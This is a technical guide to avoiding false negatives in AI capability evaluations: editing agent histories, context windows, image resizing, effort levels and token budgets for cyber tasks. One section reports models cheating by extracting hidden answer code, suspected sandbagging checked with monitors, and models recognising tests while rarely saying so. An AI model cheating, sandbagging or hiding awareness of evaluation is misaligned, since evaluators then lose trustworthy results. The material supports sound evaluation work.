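Suppose an agent running on Fable 5.2 attacks the small website from the capture-the-flag task. At step 12 it lists the files on the server, but the evaluator's scaffold cuts off the part of the list that includes a file containing a password. The agent spends the next 27 steps on the login form and gives up at step 40. The evaluator notices the fault and wants to know whether the full list would have led the agent to the flag.

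The cleanest test is to restart from step 12. The evaluator deletes everything after that step, restores the target machine from a copy saved at that moment, puts in the full list and lets the agent continue. Fable 5.2 should accept this, because the model wrote all the remaining reasoning before the point of the edit. The only loss is that the evaluator has to run the later steps again. However, the test requires a saved copy of the machine, and many scaffolds don't make one at every step.

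Correcting the model's own command at step 12 is harder. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* warns that the API can return an error if the model's latest message differs from the original. The evaluator could instead replace the whole step with their own command, with no reasoning attached, followed by that command's output. Anthropic lets customers add turns from another company's model this way, and Claude's earlier reasoning remains valid, so an evaluator's turn should work too. This restores a little of the control that prefill offered, since the evaluator can choose a past action, though not the first words of the next answer.

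The evaluator might instead keep steps 13 to 39 as they were and rerun only step 40. This is much cheaper, but it tests only whether the agent would have used the password at the end with everything else the same. Fable 5.2 returns an error in this case because the reasoning in steps 13 to 39 comes after the edited text. To continue, the evaluator can tell the API to drop that reasoning or remove it from the history themselves. The model will then receive every command and output, but its own reasoning only up to step 12.

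Losing that reasoning can change how the model behaves. For example, if the model concluded at step 25 that the login form was secure but wrote this only in its reasoning, it may now test the form again. Anthropic warns that dropping reasoning can greatly increase the number of tokens the model writes. The loss also makes the experiment harder to interpret, because the agent may fail again for lack of its earlier reasoning, or succeed because it reconsidered the problem without it. The evaluator therefore needs a control that uses the original history, including the short file list, with the same reasoning removed. Any consistent difference between the two sets of runs should then come from the file list.

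A third option is to leave the history unchanged and add the full list in a new message at the end. The API accepts this and keeps all the reasoning. But the new message draws the agent's attention to the list, so a success would show only that the agent can use the password when someone points it out.

Organisations with accounts created before 31 August 2026 can still edit histories on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so they can run the experiment on those slightly older models. Evaluators should check whether their scaffold edits histories during normal runs. A scaffold that inserts a reminder at each step and later removes it will trigger the same error on Fable 5.2, even if nobody is trying to replay anything.

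### What evaluators have found by reading the reasoning

OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5's reasoning when METR tested the model before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system's review of this reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which increased METR's confidence that the results weren't misleading. Sato, who worked on the evaluation, later said that METR had removed some longer extracts of reasoning from the published report, but that this didn't affect its conclusions. Readers therefore couldn't check all of the evidence themselves.

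METR gave more detail in November 2025, when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It collected 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. METR staff read all 30 that came from scenarios that tempt a model to do something harmful. The other 51 came from tests of AI research skills and of strategies for subverting oversight. A monitor based on GPT-5 flagged seven of these as possible sandbagging, and staff judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

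Only 31 of the 81 transcripts came from the research tasks, where sandbagging would have lowered a capability score. Finding no sandbagging in 31 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%, or a little more if the monitor misses a fifth of cases. Sandbagging at that rate would barely change an average score, but it could matter if the model sandbagged only on the most dangerous tasks. METR called its evidence weak and hoped to check the reasoning in all its main runs in future.

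The version with visible reasoning came without zero data retention, an arrangement under which a provider agrees not to store what customers send. Evaluators who keep their test questions secret so they don't end up in training data might hesitate to use that version.

In June 2026, METR (2026) received both GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version of the model, apparently one without the usual safeguards. That version should refuse much less, so fewer of its failures will be refusals, and the raw reasoning can then help evaluators distinguish sandbagging from inability in the remaining failures.

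Even with access to the model's reasoning, METR couldn't get a reliable score for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. Access to the reasoning can help an evaluator find cheating, but the evaluator still can't tell what the model would have scored without cheating.

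METR also saw the model reason about its test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, Apollo Research reports that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in the samples where it showed awareness of being tested. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model's good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

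METR found encouraging evidence about how far evaluators can trust a model's written reasoning. In its experiments, models could answer questions only by using clues. When a model had to reason in order to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always identify the clue from the written reasoning. Planning to sandbag on a long cyber task would probably require that kind of reasoning too.

A model may need very little reasoning to recognize that it is being tested, however. O'Brien cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified 72% and disclosed this in 11%. The fact that a model doesn't mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't recognized it, and some researchers look for signs of awareness in internal activations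 instead.

Reasoning could also become less informative if a company trained its models to avoid suspicious-looking thoughts. OpenAI told METR that it had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide misaligned reasoning, but METR didn't verify this. Evaluators who obtain the reasoning text should ask for the same assurance, because without it, the absence of suspicious reasoning is only weak evidence that the model isn't misaligned.

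### Copying, misuse and vetted accounts

Anthropic restricts edits mainly to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *Preserved thinking*, a help-centre article with the same title as the documentation page, describes operations that use thousands of fake accounts to copy the abilities of advanced models. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print a piece of encrypted reasoning by editing the part of the conversation that precedes it. A rival could then train a model on that text. Anthropic adds that this model might gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development.

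Tying reasoning to an account serves a similar purpose, because if Anthropic bans a distiller's account, the distiller can't move the collected transcripts to a new one. It also protects private information in leaked transcripts.

These are good reasons for restricting anonymous customers. They are weaker reasons for restricting prefill and forced tool use, which don't give access to the encrypted reasoning. Anthropic's release notes don't explain either restriction. Preventing misuse is a likely reason for rejecting prefill, since a prefilled opening that helps an evaluator get past a refusal would also help an attacker. Forced tool use makes the model act without reasoning first, so it is poorly suited to models that always reason.

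Researchers who study models want exemptions for people the company has vetted. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 forum post about the gap between company staff and outsiders, one commenter distinguishes using AI to speed up research from studying AI itself, for which prefill and fine-tuning matter much more. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage the security risks of wider access with confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and records of what each evaluator did.

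The case for exemptions is strong, because a known organisation that reads a few hundred transcripts under contract poses much less risk than thousands of fake accounts. The remaining risks are that someone steals the evaluator's password or that the evaluator carries one company's methods to another. OpenAI evidently found these risks acceptable when it gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol.

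Exemptions also look technically simple. Anthropic already applies its check on edited conversations only to some accounts, depending on when the customer opened them. It could use the same mechanism to exempt evaluators, but its public rules include no such exemption. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, yet the check applies to all of them.

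## Context windows, output caps and image limits

Evaluators can also get a false negative when a long run outgrows the context window, a reply reaches its length cap too early, or the API shrinks a photograph until the important detail disappears. The model may fail because it never had, or no longer has, the information it needs, but the final score doesn't distinguish these failures from a lack of skill.

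### What fits in a request

The figures below for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's *Context windows* and *Vision*, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and guide to images. Figures for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra may differ.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | 1,000,000 tokens | 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input |
| Longest reply | 128,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
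| Request size | 128 MB | 512 MB |
| Images per request | 600 | 1,500 |
| Largest image accepted | 8,000 pixels a side, or 3,000 if the request has more than 20 images | About 31 megapixels |

The Gemini 4 models have a context window of about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, but their replies are limited to 65,536 tokens, according to the website AI Toolbox.

Instructions, tool definitions, command outputs, images and reasoning all take up space in the context window. Claude Haiku 5.5 keeps its reasoning from earlier turns in the window, while Haiku 4.5 drops it. Haiku 5.5 also splits the same text into more tokens, so the same run fills more of the window than it does on Haiku 4.5.

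Providers change these limits often enough to affect comparisons between tests. In October 2025, only accounts on usage tier 4 or with custom rate limits could use Anthropic's 1-million-token window, according to the company's *Understanding the context window*. In March 2026, Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced that all customers could use the window with those two models and that the limit on images per request had risen from 100 to 600. On 30 April, Anthropic withdrew the larger window from two older models, leaving them with 200,000 tokens. After that, an evaluator could not repeat a 400,000-token run on either model without shortening the history.

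Anthropic raised its request limit from 32 to 128 megabytes on 28 October 2026. An image can be as large as 10 megabytes, so a request that could hold three images of that size can now hold twelve. A newer beta feature keeps the conversation on Anthropic's servers, so each request sends only the new messages. But the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request, so a scaffold needs its own copy if it runs a network scan that takes longer than that.

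### When the conversation no longer fits

If the input alone exceeds the context window, Claude's API returns an error. If the input fits but the reply fills the remaining space, Claude 4.5 and later models stop partway through, and the API returns the stop reason "model_context_window_exceeded". Evaluators can find both cases by searching their logs, and should count those runs as unfinished. GPT-6 Astra's input limit always leaves room for a full-length reply.

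It is harder to spot when an API drops part of the conversation history. CloudBase's *Context Management* describes a cloud platform that by default returns an error when a conversation is too long, but also has an "auto" setting that discards the earliest messages until the rest fit. Anthropic lets customers clear old tool results instead. In an example in its *Context editing*, the API keeps only the three latest tool uses once the conversation passes 30,000 tokens. An agent that read a useful file ten commands ago would no longer have the file's contents.

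The third possibility is compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier text. By default, Claude includes in the summary anything that would help it continue, such as the state of the task and the next steps. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Compaction* gave a default trigger of 150,000 tokens, or 15% of a 1-million-token window. An evaluator who turned compaction on and kept the default trigger would have tested the model with much less memory than it could have had.

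Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts compaction by default when the context window is 90% full. If Inspect can't determine the window's size, it prints a warning and assumes 128,000 tokens, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Compaction then begins at about 115,000 tokens. Unreleased models are the most likely to be missing from Inspect's database, so evaluators who test before release should set the threshold themselves as a number of tokens.

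### How a summary can cause a false failure

Suppose an agent is attacking a website and adds about 1,000 tokens to the conversation at each step. At step 20 it reads the home page's source code, which includes a comment naming a test account, "qa-legacy". The agent has no use for the name yet. At step 150 the conversation reaches 150,000 tokens and compaction begins. The summary covers the login form, the software versions and some ideas to try next, and describes the home page as "checked, nothing exploitable".

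At step 190 the agent finds a maintenance page that lets test accounts log in without a password. It tries "admin", "root" and "test", gives up on the page, and never finds the flag. It could have returned to the home page for the test account's name, but it saw no reason to in the summary.

The evaluator can measure the effect by running the task ten times with compaction at 150,000 tokens and ten times at 900,000. Inspect keeps the full history even when the model receives only a summary, so a program can check whether "qa-legacy" appeared in the original text but was left out of the summary.

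This search doesn't work with OpenAI's own compaction, because OpenAI encrypts the compacted history it returns. The evaluator can instead copy the conversation after compaction and ask the model, in the copy, which accounts it has found. When evaluators trigger compaction by hand, the compacted history leaves out any tools they added partway through the conversation. Unless the scaffold supplies those tools again, the agent may fail simply because it no longer has them.

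Keeping everything in the window isn't always better, because accuracy and recall get worse as the conversation grows, according to Anthropic. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports a score of 78.3% at a length of a million tokens on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can pick out the right item from many similar ones in a long conversation. MRCR v2 is a general memory test, so evaluators can't use the score to work out how many cyber tasks a model would fail for the same reason. In the same announcement, a customer says of compaction in long debugging sessions, "Details vanish." Since long contexts and compaction both lose information, evaluators should try several compaction thresholds and keep the one that gives the best results, as they would with temperature.

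A customer attacking through the same API has the same context window as the evaluator, but may have a better system for keeping notes. Inspect can warn the model to save important findings to files before compaction. In the example, the agent might not have saved "qa-legacy", because the name didn't yet seem important. A more reliable method is to log every command and output on the agent's machine and tell the agent to search the log when stuck. Searching that log for "account" would have found the comment.

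### Replies that end too early

A reply of 128,000 tokens is far longer than any command needs to be, so evaluators are more likely to run into a lower cap that they set themselves. Code samples in Anthropic's documentation use caps of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. Reasoning counts toward the cap, so a model that always reasons first may reach it before returning a command. A higher cap costs nothing extra unless the model uses the additional tokens.

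The provider's maximum can matter when a task calls for one very long output, such as a complete program, though the scaffold can ask for one file at a time instead. The maximum is more likely to matter on Gemini 4, whose replies can be only half as long. Evaluators should count the replies that stopped at the cap, rerun those tasks with a higher cap or in parts, and report how many then succeed.

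### What remains of a small detail in a photograph

APIs usually shrink oversized images without returning an error. Suppose a test question includes a 4,000-by-3,000-pixel photograph of a gel, which laboratories use to sort DNA fragments by size. Fragments of the same size form a visible band, and the answer depends on a faint band 10 pixels wide.

Claude's API limits both the longest side of an image and the number of image tokens, each of which covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the maximum side from 1,568 to 2,576 pixels. Judging by the side alone, the band would keep 6.4 of its 10 pixels. But for nearly all photographs the token limit decides the final size, as Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains. That limit is 4,784 tokens for Claude 4.7 and later models, and the largest version of this photograph that fits is 2,212 by 1,659 pixels. It needs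 79 columns and 60 rows of squares, or 4,740 tokens, and the band is now

10 × 2,212 / 4,000 = 5.5 pixels wide.

The same calculation for other models and settings gives:

| Model and setting | Photograph after shrinking | Width of the band | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, "high" or "auto" | 1,024 × 768 | 2.6 pixels | 675 |
| Claude models before 4.7 | 1,269 × 952 | 3.2 pixels | 1,564 |
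| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 1,824 × 1,368 | 4.6 pixels | 2,942 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 × 1,659 | 5.5 pixels | 4,740 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" or "auto" | 4,000 × 3,000 | 10 pixels | 14,100 |

At five pixels wide, the band is probably still visible, and a printed letter of that width may be legible. At three pixels, neighbouring bands can merge and small lettering blurs.

A change in the default image size can look like an improvement in the model. If an evaluator leaves OpenAI's detail setting on "auto", GPT-5.4 receives the photograph at the "high" size, with the band at 4.6 pixels. GPT-5.5, released seven weeks later, receives it almost at full size, with the band at about 9 pixels. Some of GPT-5.5's advantage on an image test could therefore come from the larger pictures. Google's Gemini 3 models had a similar setting, and the *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* notes that higher values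 help the model read fine text.

On Claude, the evaluator can recover all 10 pixels by cutting the photograph into four tiles of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels. Each tile uses 3,888 tokens, for a total of 15,552, a little over three times as many as the single shrunken image. A cut might run through the band, so it is safer to overlap neighbouring tiles by 100 pixels, which raises the total to 16,576. Adding the shrunken photograph as an overview brings it to 21,316, about 2% of the context window. Models before 4.7 need twelve tiles of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, which also use 15,552 tokens.

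A crop of 600 by 400 pixels around the band uses far fewer tokens (330), but it also shows the model where to look, which may be half of the problem. Evaluators can avoid this by letting the model choose its own crops with an image-editing tool. A person using the model for real laboratory work could give it the same kind of tool.

To find out which images Claude's API would shrink, the evaluator can set "oversized_image" to "error" on each one and see which the API rejects. This setting doesn't work for PDF files, whose pages the API converts to images at a size the customer can't control, so important figures should go in as separate images. With OpenAI's models, the evaluator can tell from the number of input tokens. On GPT-6 Astra, the gel photograph should add about 14,100 tokens at full size and about 2,900 if the API has shrunk it.

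### Virology questions and computer screens

Images matter most in biology tests and in tests where the model operates a computer. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the Virology Capabilities Test as a measure of practical help with virology experiments that have gone wrong. The original version had 322 questions combining text and images, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%. Under OpenAI's sizing rules for o3, the band in the gel photograph would be 2.6 pixels wide. If any of the test's images were as large as that photograph, o3 might have scored higher with tiles.

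*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) avoids the problem by leaving the images out. It reports results for the 107 text-only questions in a 279-question version of the test and excludes the other 172 (62%). It also warns readers not to treat the result as a score for the whole test. Text questions may be enough for comparing models, since *Reasoning4Sciences* cites an evaluation of 27 models in which the text questions already showed the main trends. But they can't show whether a model could help someone who photographs a failed experiment and asks what went wrong.

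An evaluator who does include the images can test whether resolution affected the score. Suppose the model got 30 image questions wrong. The evaluator reruns each one twice, once unchanged and once with the image split into tiles. The unchanged reruns show how many questions the model would get right on a second attempt without tiling. If the model gets two of the unchanged questions right and nine of the tiled ones, low resolution probably explains about seven of the failures.

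Image test results can also depend on when the test was run. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and fixed a small bug in its image encoder on 13 March, saying the fix might improve image understanding in some cases. Anyone who ran an image test before the fix should repeat it before comparing GPT-5.4 with a later model.

In computer-use tests, the model uses screenshots to choose where to click, and these accumulate in the conversation. A 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screenshot uses 2,691 tokens on recent Claude models, so about 370 of them fill the context window before the run reaches the 600-image limit. On Claude Haiku 4.5, which has a 200,000-token window and shrinks each screenshot to 1,560 tokens, the run reaches the 100-image limit first. The stricter size limit for requests with more than 20 images can also end a run. If the first message contains the 4,000-pixel gel photograph, the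 API rejects the whole request once the conversation includes a twenty-first image. Shrinking the photograph to 3,000 pixels beforehand prevents this and loses little or no detail, since the API would have reduced it to 2,212 pixels anyway.

Claude's API rejects oversized screenshots from its computer-use tools instead of shrinking them, so the scaffold has to shrink them and then convert the model's clicks back to positions on the real screen. For a screen 3,840 pixels wide, recent models accept screenshots up to 2,576 pixels wide. A button 3,000 pixels from the left edge of the screen then appears at about 2,012 in the screenshot. If the scaffold doesn't convert the position, the click lands almost 1,000 pixels too far left, and the agent appears unable to use a mouse even though it chose the right button. Evaluators can catch this before the test by asking the model to click a few targets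 at known positions.

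## How large a token budget the test needs

An agent with its whole history and a clear view of the screen can still fail because the evaluator stops it too soon. Evaluators cap the tokens for each attempt so that a stuck agent doesn't run for days at their expense. When an attempt reaches the cap, the scaffold ends it and records that the agent found no flag. The score is the same whether the agent was one command away from the flag or had made no progress.

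### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports the fewest tokens that any tested model needed to solve each of 78 capture-the-flag tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. This number grows as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. AISI's rough figures are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. Tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has checked it only for cyber and software tasks.

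Suppose an agent needs 1 million tokens for a one-hour task, and so 5 to 10 million for a ten-hour one. Under a cap of 2.5 million, it can make a full attempt at the one-hour task but will run out of tokens halfway through the ten-hour task or earlier. It will fail the longer task however skilled it is, and the evaluator may conclude that the longest task it has the skill to complete takes between one and ten hours.

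A budget also runs out faster than its size suggests, because the scaffold resends the whole conversation with every request and many evaluators count all of it. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the seventieth request holds 70,000 tokens, and the first 70 requests total about 2.5 million, of which only 70,000 are new text. A budget of 50 million allows about 315 steps, or about 750 if compaction replaces the conversation with a 5,000-token summary each time it reaches 130,000 tokens. Other evaluators count only what the model writes, as Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) do in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*. Two tests that report the same million-token cap may therefore allow very different amounts of work.

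Limits on steps or hours have the same effect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of realistic cyberattacks, allows an agent 150 steps to break into a website, 500 steps to attack the machines behind it, and two hours for each task. Under a time limit, a slow API also reduces the number of steps the agent can take.

### Cyber tests with larger budgets

Until late 2025, a modest token cap had little effect on the results of cyber tests. Models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake, so extra tokens rarely led to extra successes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes how this changed. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each ran some of their private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction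 or a similar method so that a run could continue past the context window's limit.

The newer models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and models solved them only when the budget rose towards 50 million.

Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, 100 million tokens would bring the rate to about 35%. AISI ran too few attempts to estimate exact success rates, and it couldn't fully separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. But older models gained less with the same type of scaffold, so the scaffold alone can't explain the result.

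AISI also tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent attacks through a long chain of steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step corporate network called "The Last Ones" and a seven-step industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement, so an attacker could get it too. The best run on the corporate network completed 22 of the 32 steps. On the industrial system, even the newest models averaged fewer than two steps.

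AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that later models completed the corporate attack, with a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. No model has completed it with a budget of fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a cap of 10 million would have reported that neither model could carry out the full attack. The number of completed steps would still have shown some progress, whereas a capture-the-flag task would have given a score of zero.

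### What extra tokens buy on different tasks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work beyond hacking, testing up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The main experiment used three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 on five benchmarks, with the same scaffold throughout. Results for the two cyber benchmarks came from AISI's earlier runs.

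They gave the models more room in three ways:

- They set budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt in the main experiment, 50 million for capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million for The Last Ones.
- They used compaction once a conversation passed 130,000 tokens.
- In the main experiment, they let the model submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. A separate model ended the attempt after three equivalent answers in a row.

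The model made five attempts at each task with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and five with only an acknowledgement. The researchers also calculated the effect of splitting the same total budget among ten shorter attempts. The table gives the average gains in percentage points. These gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Benchmark | Usual budget and budget tested | Larger budget | More submissions | Ten shorter attempts |
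|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1M, 10M | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000, 5M | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M, 10M | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M, 30M | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000, 10M | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The first two gains in the "larger budget" column varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 tasks. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because evaluators already give them large budgets. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a model can search, revise and check its work. An agent that tries an exploit finds out at once whether it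 worked, but a model answering a medical question without tools has little to check its answer against. Every run used compaction, so the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed.

Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Such feedback is realistic in a hacking test. In a virology test, the real user might wait weeks for a result, so an evaluator who immediately tells the model that an answer is wrong gives it help the user wouldn't have.

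Splitting a token budget across several attempts helps only if each attempt is long enough to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts beat one long attempt once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens. That threshold was 5 to 10 million tokens on TerminalBench and at least 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues didn't calculate it for the cyber benchmarks, but a long attack is more like the software tasks, so evaluators with a small budget should probably run a few long attempts.

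With very large budgets, the advice can change. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, with 100 million tokens per session. They compared each agent's progress with the simplest alternative, starting afresh many times and keeping the best result. The best of ten independent attempts, for example, has a 10 in 11 chance of beating an eleventh, because each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best. The agents at first improved faster than fresh starts would have, but later more slowly.

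On a packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat both one long session and ten short ones. The rating differences imply that the three sessions would produce the better solution about 82% of the time against the long session and 89% against the ten short ones. Evaluators should therefore try fresh attempts before concluding that a model has reached its limit, even if its long attempts have stopped improving.

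### Why a fixed cap also understates progress

A fixed token cap hides more of what newer models can do. McFadyen and colleagues looked for three kinds of improvement between generations on six of the benchmarks. Newer models solved more tasks on all six, and on five they solved the tasks within their reach more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. If models had improved mainly by using fewer tokens, a small budget would easily show their progress. But a model that has just become able to finish a very long attack may still need 30 million tokens for it.

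AISI measured how the token cap affects time horizons, defined here as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best models from about 2 hours to 14. For models released in the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the set, as of May 2026, took people 12 hours, but that uncertainty alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

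*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit research institute MIRI, reports that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Newer models may therefore keep improving up to larger budgets without improving faster at every budget. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

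### Cases where a small budget is enough

An attempt that reaches the token cap doesn't always need more tokens. In the joint international testing described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model usually ran out of tokens on the hacking tasks it failed, while another gave up long before the limit. The testers calculated from the logs how each model would have scored under different caps. They concluded that the first model was probably using its tokens inefficiently and that the budget wasn't the main problem. This method takes little compute, but logs can't show what an agent would have done after the attempt ended.

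Some long tasks also need fewer tokens than the general trend suggests. Under AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take people eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. Human time is therefore a rough guide to a first budget, and evaluators shouldn't assume that a model will fail a long task on a small budget.

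AISI has kept the 2.5-million-token cap for its series of time horizons to compare models over time. The cap also keeps the tasks difficult enough to distinguish between models. In May, AISI wrote that without the cap, success rates would be too high to calculate time horizons. It acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do.

In a review of ways to score agents, METR (2026) considers a fixed-budget score sufficient for most purposes if scores level off at a fairly low budget. If scores keep rising even at high spending, METR considers a fixed-budget score unsatisfactory and notes that measuring how much each increase in spending adds can be useful. Evaluators can run one test with a fixed cap to compare model generations and another with a much larger cap to judge what an attacker could achieve.

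### Effort levels in place of thinking budgets

Evaluators must also decide how much a model should reason at each step, but many APIs no longer let them set this as a number of tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still accept a reasoning budget, such as 16,000 tokens per reply, but AWS's *Adaptive thinking* lists the setting as deprecated. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and the Fable models return an error if a request sets one. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that the setting "has no direct replacement".

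Customers instead choose an effort level, which on recent Claude models is low, medium, high, xhigh or max. OpenAI's reasoning models also take a named level, according to documentation from the software company Docker. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the level as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The level affects everything the model writes, including its tool calls, so an agent on low effort tends to reason less and run fewer commands.

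Evaluators mainly lose the ability to hold the amount of reasoning constant when they compare models. McFadyen and colleagues gave every model a reasoning budget of 16,000 tokens per reply, and nobody can repeat that on Fable 5.2. The same level can also mean different amounts of reasoning on different models. Anthropic calibrated the levels differently for Sonnet 5.5 than for Sonnet 5, and it advises customers to retest several levels when they change models.

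Default effort settings can also cause mistakes. Opus 5 defaults to high effort, while Opus 5.5 defaults to medium. An evaluator who doesn't set the effort level for either model tests the newer one at lower effort and might wrongly conclude that it had barely improved.

Anthropic says that high effort gives Fable 5.2 most of its gain in capability, and suggests max effort for measuring the most the model can do. But it also warns that max can make Opus 4.7 overthink some tasks. A small trial at high, xhigh and max will show which level works best, provided the token budgets are large enough, because an agent that reasons twice as much at each step will complete fewer steps before it reaches the same cap.

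The token limit on each reply also has to leave room for the extra reasoning. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested 11 models on the same prompt, first with a limit of 1,500 tokens and then with 8,000. Eight ran out of tokens under the lower limit and returned unusable answers, but all 11 gave valid answers under the higher one.

On some models, Anthropic also offers a feature called *Task budgets*, which lets the evaluator tell Claude how many tokens it has for the whole run. Claude sees a countdown and tries to finish in time. Without such a message, an agent doesn't know about the evaluator's cap. Telling it might improve the result, because the agent can plan its work around the budget, and METR thinks that agents should ideally know their budget. But an agent that believes it is nearly out of tokens may wrap up early, and the log will then show that the agent ended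 the attempt itself. The evaluator should count these attempts separately from those in which the agent gave up with plenty of tokens left.

### Raising the budget until the curve flattens

A practical procedure starts small and spends more only on the attempts that need it:

1. Run each task five times with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Save the conversation and the state of the target machine whenever an attempt reaches the cap.
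2. Double the cap and continue the saved attempts from where they stopped.
3. Plot the share of attempts that have succeeded against the cap, with each doubling the same distance apart. Note how many attempts are still running.
4. Repeat until the curve flattens or the money runs out.

Resuming an attempt with a larger budget works only if the agent doesn't know its budget or knew the final budget from the start. An agent that has hurried to finish within 2.5 million tokens hasn't made the same attempt as one that expected 40 million. If the scaffold can't resume an attempt, the evaluator can run everything once at the highest affordable cap, record the number of tokens used at each success, and use that log to calculate the score at every smaller cap.

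For example, an evaluator makes 100 attempts, five at each of 20 tasks:

| Cap per attempt | Found the flag | Stopped without it | Reached the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5M | 22 | 8 | 70 |
| 5M | 27 | 15 | 58 |
| 10M | 33 | 23 | 44 |
| 20M | 38 | 31 | 31 |
| 40M | 43 | 37 | 20 |

McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of a curve as

g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

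which gives the gain in percentage points for a tenfold increase in tokens. Here it is (43 − 38) / 0.301, or about 17 points. They treat anything below 1 point as a sign that growth has nearly stopped. By this standard, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. The standard is strict, however. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, two extra successes in the second half of the budget are enough to exceed it.

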